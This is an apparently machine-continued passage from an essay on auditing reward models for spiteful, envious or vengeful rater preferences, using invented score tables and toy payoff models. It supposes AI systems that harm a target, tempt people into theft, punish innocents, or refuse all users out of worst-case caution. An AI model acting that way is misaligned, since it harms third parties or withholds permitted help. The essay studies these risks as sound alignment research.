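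The labels also mix what raters want to happen with how well an answer is written. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note that raters weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the data record only which answer they preferred. To separate the two, an auditor can ask new raters to judge some of the same pairs twice, once for the writing and once for what they would like to happen. Raters may not admit to wanting revenge, but their judgments of the writing should at least show which pairs differ in writing quality.

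### Pairs of answers that differ in one fact

The next step is to write new questions, each with two answers that differ in only one relevant way. Suppose a user who sells bread at a weekly market asks how to have a better season. Both answers give the same advice about recipes and signs, then end with one extra sentence. In the harmful answer, this sentence suggests asking the organizers to move a stallholder named Tom to a corner where few customers pass. In the harmless answer, it suggests asking them to confirm the winter opening hours. The harmless answer includes an extra sentence because reward models often give longer answers higher scores, so the harmful sentence might otherwise raise the score just by adding length.

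In the basic version of the question, Tom sells candles, earns less than the user and has done nothing wrong. Each other version changes one of these facts. The table gives invented scores for one reward model.

| What the question says about Tom | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 1.1 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| He earns more than the user | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| He and the user are competing for an award that carries no money | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
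| He spread a false rumor about the user's bread | 2.3 | 1.3 | +1.0 |

The auditor should compare the gaps between scores for answers to the same question, and ignore differences between scores for answers to different questions, such as 1.1 and 2.3. Training compares only answers to the same question, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one question would not change any of the probabilities the model learned to predict.

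In the basic version, only someone who wanted Tom to lose for its own sake, or who wanted a bigger lead over him, would favor the harmful answer. The gap of −0.5 gives that answer a 38% chance of winning, which shows no sign of spite strong enough to outweigh the objections to hurting Tom. Adding the rumor raises the gap to 1.0 and the chance to 73%, which suggests retribution or deterrence. To tell these two motives apart, the auditor could add that Tom has corrected the rumor and is leaving the market for good.

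The gap also rises by 0.6 when Tom earns more, which fits both envy and concern for fairness. To tell the two apart, the auditor could write a question in which the organizers mistakenly gave the user the best spot, and see how the model scores an offer to swap.

The award raises the gap by only 0.1, which may be due to the particular wording. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.8 across wordings, averaging over 50 wordings of each version leaves a standard error of about 0.16 on the difference between two versions. That would be precise enough to detect the change of 0.6 but not the change of 0.1.

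Spite, by contrast, would raise the gap by about the same amount in every version, because it does not depend on what Tom did or has. A gap of +0.4 in all four versions would therefore be a strong warning, although raters who always want a bigger lead could also have caused it. The auditor could check which caused it by replacing the move to the corner with a harm that does not affect Tom's sales.

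He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, automated a similar procedure. Their program reads two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes reasons for the difference in score, such as "breaks the solution into steps". A language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, the reason passes. He and colleagues used the results to train the program to propose reasons that pass.

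Even after this training, at most 48% of the proposed reasons passed in both directions, compared with 36% for reasons from the language model GPT-4o on the same reward model. An auditor should therefore test both adding and removing a harmful sentence before attributing a score to malice. Adding the sentence might raise the score of a dull answer only because it makes the answer more specific, in which case removing it from a detailed answer might have no effect.

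He and colleagues also used the program with 50 pairs of answers to look for biases in one reward model. They found six, all concerning style: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, covering extra topics, sounding decisive, and adding precise statements of uncertainty. Finding only these biases is weak evidence that the reward model had no malicious component, because they kept only reasons that seemed unrelated to the quality of an answer, and the 50 general pairs may have included few in which anyone could get hurt.

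Style is still a serious problem for the audit. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still favored long, flattering and overconfident answers, as well as the styles of particular language models. The order of the answers also affected them. Vengeful advice often sounds decisive, so it may score higher for that reason alone. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a way to find such attributes and reduce their influence by editing only the last layer of the reward model. If a score gap favoring harmful answers disappears after such an edit, style probably caused it.

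### Reading the answers that win

Paired answers test only the harms that the auditor thought of. To find others, the auditor can generate a thousand answers to each question, keep the ten that the reward model scores highest, and mix them with ten chosen at random. Readers who don't know which are which then mark every answer that would make somebody suffer. If they mark many more of the high-scoring answers than the random ones, the auditor should write new pairs to find out why.

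Strong selection can reveal preferences too small to notice in ordinary scores. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues give the standard formula for a system trained to score well without drifting too far from its original behavior:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s × score).

Here s is how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose a system gives a harmful answer 1% of the time before training, and the reward model scores that answer 0.1 higher than the harmless alternative. After training with s = 1, the system still gives the harmful answer about 1% of the time, but with s = 50 the rate rises to 60%.

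An auditor can score every possible answer when answers are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of a word, and these vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. One model ranked versions of "love" and "wonder" near the top and words for murderers and rapists near the bottom.

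Christian and colleagues also found that reward models systematically gave very low scores to ordinary words for groups such as Jews, Black people and homosexuals. They suggest that this may be an unintended result of training models to be harmless, perhaps because many of the hateful answers that raters rejected mentioned these groups. A low score for naming a group doesn't show that the model rewards hurting its members, but it could be a reason to test for that. The auditor could rerun the market questions with Tom as a member of the group and see whether the gap in favor of harming him grows.

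The models differed a great deal, even when they came from the same developer, so a clean result for one is weak evidence about another. The scores also depended on how the question was framed. The models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but a negatively worded question reversed this. An auditor should therefore ask both what the user ought to do and what the user ought to avoid.

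### What pooling many raters hides

A reward model can pass all these tests even though some of its raters were malicious. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) attributes this to hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input. The rater's identity is usually hidden because developers pool everyone's comparisons.

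With unlimited data and a model free to give each answer any score, the standard training method provably ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. Under this rule, a rater's influence depends on how they rank the answers, and very strong feelings about one answer add little.

An invented example shows how the fitted scores can hide malicious preferences. Suppose ordinary raters choose a harmful answer over a harmless one 30% of the time, and malicious raters choose it 90% of the time. If one rater in ten is malicious, the harmful answer wins 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36% of comparisons, and the fitted score gap (harmful minus harmless) is −0.58. Without the malicious raters, the gap would be −0.85. The harmful answer scores lower in both cases, and the scores would be the same if nobody were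 malicious and every rater chose the harmful answer 36% of the time.

Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favors answers that most people find acceptable and lowers the rank of polarizing ones. This usually works against a malicious minority, but there are several situations in which the minority's preference can still surface:

- **The other raters don't care.** If they choose at random, the harmful answer wins 54% of the time. The gap is only 0.16, but with s = 30 it multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 120.
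- **Malicious raters gather on one topic.** If they make up 40% of the people who answer questions about a local feud, the harmful answer again wins 54% of the time, although they are only a tenth of raters overall.
- **Developers keep only the majority's choice.** Halpern and colleagues say that many do. With enough raters for each comparison, a 54% share becomes a clear win, while a 36% share disappears from the data.
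- **Raters try to influence the result.** Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can have a reason to misreport what they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that they can also choose which comparisons to supply.

The malicious preference can also be the majority's. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot that learns not to mention grants for poor students, because most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer to read about something else. Similarly, if most raters mildly enjoyed jokes about a small group and its members hated them, the reward model could still score the jokes above the alternatives. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, likewise warns that Borda count can rank first an option that harms a minority.

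Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training the model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range would indicate hidden context. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method detected the difference in goals without being given each rater's goal. An auditor could use it to find answers about harm on which raters are unusually divided, but would still have to find out why.

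*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either/or choices reveal only the average preference. An even split might mean that raters fall into two firm camps, that each rater wavers, or that none of them has a preference but they had to choose anyway. Letting raters decline to choose identifies the last case. Asking the same rater the same question twice distinguishes firm camps from wavering, because raters in firm camps disagree with each other more often than they change their own answers.

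In the example with 10% malicious raters, two different raters would disagree 46% of the time, while one rater asked twice would give different answers 40% of the time. If all raters were alike, both figures would be 46%. If around 600 raters answered the question twice, the six-point difference would be about three times its standard error. They would have to answer independently each time, but a rater who remembered their first answer might repeat it.

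Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data and warn that lasting disagreement may not reflect a meaningful difference in values. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how raters value answers, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that without such assumptions, no fixed number of repeats is guaranteed to reveal which answer has the higher average value. Repeats can therefore show that a divided group exists, but not always how much its members care.

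Another approach is to fit several rewards instead of one. *MiCRo* (2025) describes a mixture with one reward for each subgroup of raters and weights that depend on the question. AllotNet similarly combines several sets of values according to known facts about the context. A malicious subgroup might get its own reward in such a model, which would make the subgroup much easier to find. This would probably happen only if the subgroup was fairly large and its choices differed from other raters' on many questions.

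A high score for harm does not prove that any rater wanted it. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that compute every score from the same limited set of features. Such a model can rank one answer above another even though every rater preferred the second, because fitting the other comparisons well can require weights that get this one wrong. An auditor who finds a malicious component should therefore check the original comparisons before accusing the raters.

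### Taking a score apart

Several recent tools break a score into parts, which could in principle expose a malicious part directly. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate what raters share from what is particular to each of them. Their method needs data that record who made each comparison. The score of an answer for rater u is

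score = e · V(w + δ_u).

Here e is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the answer, and V is a small set of basic rewards that apply to everyone. The weights w are the same for all raters, and δ_u is rater u's deviation from them. If a few raters were malicious, their malice should appear in their δ_u, while a motive common to nearly everyone would appear in w.

The weights on the basic rewards can be negative, so one rater can reward what another penalizes, as a kind rater and a spiteful one would. An earlier method, LoRe, did not allow negative weights. In a test with simulated raters who had opposing tastes, using only one basic reward, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, no better than chance, and the new method predicted 89%.

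Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could recover differences they had planted. They created 60 simulated raters who judged the same 1,200 answers according to different mixtures of ten concepts. In one test, each rater's own fitted reward predicted 91% of their choices, while a single reward fitted to everyone predicted 52%. In a second test, they planted two groups with opposite preferences in data from PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%.

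The individual weights did not improve predictions of the real preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment, another large dataset. For new raters with only five comparisons each, they made predictions slightly worse. Some of the raters may still have been malicious. Eldagla and colleagues say the method could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the network represents differently. Even among the simulated raters, it matched only about half to their own planted reward. By contrast, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports strong personalization from five examples on a different dataset, so the result may depend a good deal on the data.

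They also tried to identify what the shared reward contains. For each of 11 concepts, such as confidence or formatting, a language model wrote pairs of answers that differed in that concept. The average difference between their representations gave a direction to compare with the reward. However, the direction depended on which language model wrote the pairs, and for repetition, two models' directions were partly opposite. An auditor who built a "spite" direction from one language model's examples of spiteful writing might mostly be measuring that model's style, so the examples should come from several writers.

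Concept-bottleneck reward models are easier to interpret because their designers name the components in advance. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rates each answer on ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and readability. The score is a weighted sum of these ratings, with weights that depend on the question. A language model supplied the training labels. Since labeling everything would be expensive, the method selects the labels likely to be most informative.

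None of the ten concepts is malice, so malice could show up only indirectly, perhaps as a low weight on safety. But the design suits the problem well, because a developer could add a concept such as "leaves a third person worse off" and see how its weight changed with the question. If the weight was negative when Tom was innocent and positive when he had spread the rumor, it would show directly that the model rewards punishment. This would work only if the ratings for the new concept were accurate.

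The third kind of tool finds the concepts itself. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model whose score is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. GPT-4o described each feature after reading passages that activated it. A feature for ethical considerations had a positive weight, while features for offensive language and harmful advice had negative ones.

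These weights are reassuring, but they don't rule out malice. A polite letter that gets an innocent man fired might activate neither of the negative features. The feature descriptions are also loose. The "offensive" feature responded to insults, and also to a joke about a bar and advice about living frugally under a false name. *SparseRM* (2025), which uses a similar method, lists features such as "negation or disagreement" and "joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". Someone looking for cruelty would have to check whether the second responds equally to friendly and vicious pranks.

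If a developer found a feature for malice, they could probably reduce its influence. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed. Their largest model also beat the reward models they compared it with on a standard benchmark, so making a score easier to interpret doesn't have to make it less accurate.

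Eldagla, He, Laguna, Zhang and their colleagues do not report testing any of these tools on spite, envy or sadism. The tools' findings mostly concern style, quality and general safety. These results don't show whether the tools would find a malicious component if there were one.

### Planting malice on purpose

The missing experiment is a control with a known answer. Researchers would have spiteful raters label a known share of a set of comparisons, train a reward model on the full set, and check whether the audit detects the spite. The planted preferences in PRISM are a precedent, as is the test of AllotNet on a simulated population with known values.

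The table shows how large an effect to expect for the same hypothetical raters as before. Ordinary raters choose the harmful answer 30% of the time, and spiteful raters choose it 90% of the time.

| Spiteful raters | Harmful answer wins | Score gap | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 | – |
| 1% | 30.6% | −0.82 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 33% | −0.71 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 36% | −0.58 | 0.27 |
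| 20% | 42% | −0.32 | 0.52 |

An auditor who looked only for positive gaps would miss the spite in every row. Comparing each model with the one trained without spiteful raters would work better. With 50 wordings and a standard error of 0.16, this audit should usually detect a 20% share of spiteful raters, but detecting a 5% share would take about 500 wordings.

A real audit would be harder, because there is no spite-free copy of the model to compare with. Changing the facts about Tom would not help much, since spiteful raters favor hurting him in every version. Their effect would look just like a slightly weaker objection to harm among ordinary raters. The control might therefore show that paired answers can reveal envy and retribution, which depend on the facts, but can reveal a spiteful minority only if the data also record who made each comparison or include repeated questions.

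The researchers should train several models for each share of spiteful raters, because results vary between training runs. When Eldagla and colleagues changed only the random starting point, accuracy varied by about 3 percentage points. The researchers should also train models with no malicious raters and models with the same shares of competitive or vengeful raters. Without these models, the experiment would measure how often the audit detects spite but not how often it raises a false alarm, which matters a great deal when spite is rare. The auditors should not know which models are which.

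Simulated raters who follow a formula are simpler than real people. Researchers could instead pay people to label answers as a spiteful person would, though they might exaggerate. An audit that missed this exaggerated spite would probably miss real spite too, but even an audit that detected it might miss people who are only occasionally spiteful.

If the audit misses the planted raters, the researchers can change one condition at a time to find out why. They could supply ten times as many comparisons about harm with the same share of spiteful raters. If the audit then detects them, the original data contained too few relevant comparisons. The researchers could also have a different language model rewrite the test answers. If the result changes, the audit was responding to surface wording.

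Merged labels need a different check. The researchers could plant two groups of raters, one that wants wrongdoers to suffer for what they did and one that wants only to deter them, and give both groups only questions on which they would choose the same answer. The two reward models would then be trained on identical data, so any difference in motive that the audit found between them could not have come from the raters.

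## What a system optimizes when a motive is misread

If a designer follows Harsanyi and excludes malicious preferences, the system may keep a malicious preference that looks harmless or delete a harmless one that looks malicious. Including every preference would not solve the problem because, as Goodin points out in *Laundering preferences* (2010), a sum of utilities does not distinguish between the gain from feeding a starving man and the gain from indulging his sadism.

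In the examples below, the system makes any deletions, then adds up everyone's utility and picks the option with the highest total. All payoffs are in coins.

### Spite and competitiveness

Suppose n people each have the utility u = m − σo, where o is the payoff of one target. The target cares only about o. Adding all the utilities gives

total = (payoffs of the n people) + (1 − nσ)o.

The target's weight is therefore 1 − nσ, while everyone else's is 1. With σ = 0.3 and n = 4, the target's weight is −0.2. The system's objective then rises by 0.2 for every coin the target loses, until the target has none left. The system would spend one coin of someone else's money if that destroyed more than five of the target's.

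None of the four has to be especially hostile. Acting alone, each would refuse to pay 1 coin to destroy 3 of the target's, because the loss is worth only 0.9 coins to them. The target also suffers before the weight turns negative. With two spiteful people the weight is 0.4, so the system would take a coin from the target whenever someone else gained more than 0.4 of a coin from it.

A designer might notice the hostility but mistake it for competitiveness, and keep it because sales contests and games are mostly harmless. Real competition over margins does little damage when the system adds up people's utilities. If five colleagues all value their leads over each other equally, the leads cancel, because one person's lead is another's deficit, and the total is just the sum of their payoffs. Spite doesn't cancel, because it lowers the weight on everyone's payoff. If each of the five has σ = 0.3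 toward each of the other four, each person's payoff has a weight of 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2 in the total, and the system could raise the total by making all five poorer. They would even approve, since each would give up a coin to make the other four lose one.

The opposite mistake suppresses harmless contests. Suppose two friends want to play chess. Each gives up an hour worth 1 coin, winning is worth 5 coins to the winner, and losing is worth −2 to the loser. The total is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the game is worth playing. If the system deletes their feelings about winning and losing as spite, only the 2 coins of lost time remain, and an assistant that manages their calendars would cancel the game.

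Leaving competitive feelings out of an objective does not always change the decision. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares governments that count people's feelings about relative consumption with governments that refuse to. A government that counts them typically raises marginal tax rates, because one person's spending makes others feel poorer. A government that refuses to count them often arrives at very similar rules, perhaps because it sees spending to keep up with others as a mistake and wants to discourage it. A designer should therefore work out what the system would do with and without the disputed preference before putting much effort into classifying it.

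### Envy and concern for fairness

Suppose two people care about fairness, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, and the system can give them 10 coins each or give one of them 21 and the other none. The equal split leaves no gap, so total utility is 20. With the unequal split, the richer person's utility is 21 − 0.4 × 21 = 12.6 and the poorer person's is 0 − 1 × 21 = −21, so total utility is −8.4.

| What the system counts | 10 each | 21 and 0 | Choice |
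|---|---|---|---|
| Money, α and β | 20 | −8.4 | 10 each |
| Money and β | 20 | 12.6 | 10 each |
| Money only | 20 | 21 | 21 and 0 |

A system that mistakes their concern for envy and deletes all of it gives everything to one person to gain one extra coin. In the middle row, deleting α alone would not change the choice. The danger is greatest when the data cover only people who had less than others, because deleting α then leaves only money to optimize.

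A designer could avoid this by treating equality as a separate rule instead of as part of anyone's utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people's preferences about their own welfare from their all-things-considered preferences, which include moral concerns. It argues that adding up everyone's preferences uniformly seems less appropriate when they are moral judgments, and that the preferences developers collect are usually just information about what matters. The economists Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2023) take the other approach in *Optimal Taxation and Social Preferences*, where they include Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion in individual utilities to work out the best income tax.

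If the system misreads envy as fairness and keeps it, it can block gains that cost nobody anything. Suppose a firm could pay a colleague a bonus of 5 coins, and an envious employee who already earns less has α = 1.2, meaning that each coin added to the gap counts as a loss of 1.2 for that employee. The bonus adds 5 to the total and the envy subtracts 6, so the system cancels the bonus. At the average α that Nunnari and Pozzi found, 0.467, it would take three such employees to cancel it.

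### Sadism and retribution

Wanda thinks an unpunished theft is bad, while Victor enjoys seeing thieves lose. Suppose a thief takes 10 coins from a stranger, and the system can spend 5 to make the thief lose 10. The theft only moves money, so it doesn't change the total by itself. The table gives the totals if three people like Wanda are watching, or three like Victor, each with a punishment weight of 0.6.

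| | No theft | Theft without punishment | Theft with full punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people like Wanda | 0 | −18 | −15 |
| Three people like Victor | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With three Wandas, the system punishes a theft that has happened, but preventing the theft scores higher. With three Victors, it gains 3 coins from every theft it punishes. A designer who treated Victor's enjoyment as a legitimate wish for justice, and so kept it, would give the system a reason to find offenders, leave money unlocked and tempt people into stealing. The system would gain just as much by convincing the three Victors that an innocent man was a thief and then punishing him.

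This can happen without any sadists. Comparisons of deserved punishments for past offenses are consistent with Victor's motive as well as Wanda's, so a reward model trained on Wanda's answers could represent her wish as a bonus for punishing. The error would hardly affect a chatbot that answers one question about a past theft, but it could matter a lot in an agent that influences whether thefts happen. Developers could reduce the risk by asking raters to compare a punished theft with no theft.

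Discarding the wish for retribution because it was misread as sadism creates a different problem. Punishing the thief then looks like a pure loss of 15 coins, so a system that judges each case separately would never punish, and potential offenders would learn this. Suppose vandals damage property ten times a year if nobody punishes them and twice if they expect punishment. Each act of vandalism costs 9 coins overall, and each punishment costs another 15. Never punishing loses 90 coins a year, while always punishing loses 2 × (9 + 15) = 48. A system that compared whole policies would still punish vandals, even if it gave no weight to anyone's wish for retribution. But a reward model that scores one response at a time may not make that comparison.

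Macé and colleagues accept that competitors might offer worse deals to a system that seems less spiteful, but expect the effect to be small, partly because competitors may know little about what shaped its preferences. They also describe how training can fail to correct excessive punishment. If every agent cooperates because one betrayal would bring permanent retaliation, no agent retaliates during training, so training doesn't make the retaliation milder.

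### When a small error stays small

A designer may misread a motive because of a small mistake about how people choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give conditions under which the resulting error is also small:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between the assumed and actual choices.

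The mismatch is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues prove that without this condition, a tiny bias in behavior can cause a huge error, although they designed the bias in their proof to do so.

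They tested the result on simulated agents in small mazes and in the video game Lunar Lander, and on data from ten people who played the game and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model of behavior came closer to the real one, the error in the inferred reward shrank. This is encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the experiments could not show one motive being mistaken for another.

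The coin-burning formula satisfies the condition over any limited range of σ. Suppose selfish people can pay 1 coin to destroy 3 of someone else's. With τ = 1, they do it by mistake 27% of the time. If curiosity raises this to 32%, a researcher who doesn't allow for curiosity infers a σ of 0.08 instead of 0. That error is minor for one person, but if the system adds up the utilities of 13 such people who all have the same colleague as a target, the colleague's weight falls from 1 to about −0.05.

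*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reaches more pessimistic conclusions, partly because it sets a stricter standard. It shows that the usual model of noisy choice still identifies the best plan if people sometimes take every action and take the best one most often. The model gets the whole ranking of plans right only if its sole error is in the temperature τ. A model that assumes people never make mistakes tolerates no error. A designer who wants to remove malice needs to know more than which plan is best, because deleting part of the reward can make a different plan the best.

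Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all plans the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. In all the usual noisy choice models, a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behavior. They show that no model with this property can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred reward and the true one if the observed behavior differs even slightly from what the model predicts.

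People who hardly care about an outcome behave almost identically whether they want it or not. Someone with σ = 0.01 who can destroy three coins for free does so 50.75% of the time, and someone with σ = −0.01 does so 49.25% of the time. But a system that served the first person would destroy the coins, while one that served the second would protect them.

In a later, fuller version, Skalse and Abate say that such near-indifferent people may be unlikely. That seems right for a person's reward as a whole, since most people clearly care about their own money. But it is less reassuring for the weight they put on a stranger's payoff, which averaged only 0.047 among Stanley and colleagues' students. When a decision leaves their own money unchanged, the system has only that small weight to guide it.

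Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between parameters, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank everything in opposite order, as with weights of 0.01 and −0.01. How much the objection matters depends on what the system does with the estimate. Getting the sign of such a weight wrong does little harm when a few coins are at stake, but a great deal if the system pushes the outcome as far as it can in the wrong direction.

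A slightly wrong belief about the odds can also produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one. If the farmer's learned reward included a gain of 10,000 when a storm flattened his neighbor's wheat and an equal loss when it didn't, the two would cancel out at a 50% chance of that happening, but a belief that the chance was 51% would leave an expected gain of 200. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the rewards a method may consider could exclude such cases, as the formula m − σo does, but the true reward must still be among those allowed.

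Later work adds qualifications. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives an explicit limit on how much error a learner's inaccurate beliefs about hidden facts add when it learns from comparisons. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning a task. In general, their behavior reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. If they choose in the usual noisy way, an observer can learn more, but the accuracy depends on how often they encounter each situation. Chances to hurt an innocent person are rare, so estimates of preferences in those situations would be among the least reliable.

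In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality made reward inference far worse than the irrationality itself did. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) develops one remedy, which is to learn how people behave in tasks where the researcher already knows the reward. For example, a researcher could pay people a fixed sum for each coin that a computer player loses, and see how often they err when harm is their assigned goal.

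### Options the person never had

Whether a choice looks malicious or kind depends on the alternatives, and an observer may be wrong about what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because he didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

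Suppose a player in a money-burning game misreads the screen and thinks he must burn either 10 or 20 of his partner's coins, at no cost to himself. He burns 10, the kinder option. If the researcher thinks the player could have burned 0, 5 or 10, the player seems to have picked the cruelest option, and the best-fitting σ is as high as the procedure allows. If the researcher adds 20 to the options, the best-fitting σ falls to about 0.02.

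Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people who showed a robot routes through four mazes containing lava. The table gives the robot's average regret, which is how much worse it did than if it had known the person's real options. "Best" means the best of all the options that the person had or the robot assumed.

| Options the robot assumed | Person had the best option | Person lacked it |
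|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | 0.04 | Not possible |
| All of the person's, plus others | −0.04 | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | −0.001 | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every case, so most errors did no harm. But regret reached 24.7 in the worst case, which corresponds to the player who misread the screen. In that case, the person's choice could be the worst of the options the robot assumed, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

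Comparisons of written answers largely avoid this problem, because the developer knows which two answers the rater saw. The problem is more serious for a system that learns from everyday behavior. A manager who cuts one worker's pay may have had to choose between that and firing him.

### How optimization enlarges an error

Even a large error in a reward can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors are dangerous when they are larger for the options that optimization favors.

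The error from missing spite grows with the target's loss. In the example with four spiteful people, the correct weight on the target is 1 and the system uses −0.2, so the error is 1.2 for every coin the target loses. If no available plan costs the target more than 1 coin, the error is at most 1.2. But if the system searches widely enough to find a plan that costs the target 1,000 coins, it scores that plan at 200 and prefers it to one that would bring other people 50 coins.

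*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on when optimizing an imperfect score becomes harmful. Optimization stays useful if extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the harmful case "strong", meaning that the true value falls on average as the score rises. A system that has learned to value harm may be especially prone to this case, because it is usually easier to destroy a lot than to create a lot.

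*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs an example in which a reward appears predictive in training, but optimizing it lowers the share of truly acceptable answers. A reward model with a malicious component could likewise predict nearly all of its raters' choices, because few comparisons involve harm to anyone.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad answer if its score lies between the system's initial average score and the score of the best answer. A system might therefore give vengeful advice for much of its training, even though the reward model ranks better advice higher.

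### Choosing which error to risk

A designer who cannot be sure of a motive has to decide how much evidence justifies deleting it. Let p be the probability that the motive is malicious, K the cost of keeping a malicious preference, and D the cost of deleting a harmless one. Keeping the preference costs pK on average and deleting it costs (1 − p)D, so the designer should delete it when

p > D / (D + K).

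In the example of the two people, the system can give them 10 coins each, or give one 21 and the other none. If they care about fairness and the system deletes that preference, the total is −8.4 instead of 20, so D is 28.4. If they are only envious and the system mistakes their envy for fairness and keeps it, it chooses a total of 20 coins when 21 were available, so K is 1. The threshold is 28.4/29.4, or about 97%, so the designer should delete the preference only if it is at least that likely to be envy.

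For spite and competitiveness, wrongly keeping the preference may be the worse error. If keeping spite would cost the target 10 coins and deleting competitiveness would cancel a chess game worth 1, the preference should be deleted when the chance that it is spite exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A person flagged by the 90% accurate test described earlier has a 40% chance of being spiteful, which is more than enough to justify deletion here, although the same chance of envy would be far too low in the earlier case.

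Russell (2019) points out in *Provably Beneficial AI* that developers usually train image classifiers as if all mistakes were equally bad, although labeling a person as a gorilla is far worse than most. He recommends that a system also be uncertain about how bad each mistake is, answer "don't know" in risky cases, and ask people for more information.

The designer can also use the threshold to decide when to ask a question. At a 40% chance of envy, the designer keeps the preference and loses 0.4 coins on average, so a question that settled whether the motive is envy would be worth at most 0.4 coins. If the stakes were 1,000 times larger, it would be worth up to 400. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) is about choosing questions that target what the existing evidence leaves open. Here, a good question would be what the two people would give up if they were ahead of someone else.

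Asking people about their motives works less well when they hide them, and people have a reason to hide spite if they know the system discards preferences based on spite and acts on those based on fairness.

### Keeping several hypotheses

A system can act while still uncertain about a person's motive. Russell imagines a person who values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51, and a robot that knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 of either or 50 of each. Two staples are worth the most at first, but the robot would respond by making 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the values are close and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51. A robot with no information about how the dollar is split should also make 50 of each, since 90 of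 either item would be worth only $45 on average.

Some responses work fairly well whether or not a user is malicious. The table gives invented values for three responses to a user whose landlord wrongly kept a deposit.

| Response | User wants justice | User wants cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to ruin the landlord's reputation | 10 | −30 |
| Explain how to recover the deposit | 8 | −1 |
| Refuse to help | 0 | 0 |

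A system that looked only at the worst outcome of each response would refuse everyone, because refusing never scores below 0. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this excessive caution by considering regret, which is how far a response falls short of the best one available. Refusing could fall short by 10 and helping to ruin the landlord by 30, but explaining how to recover the deposit never falls short by more than 2.

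### Ignoring all negative weights

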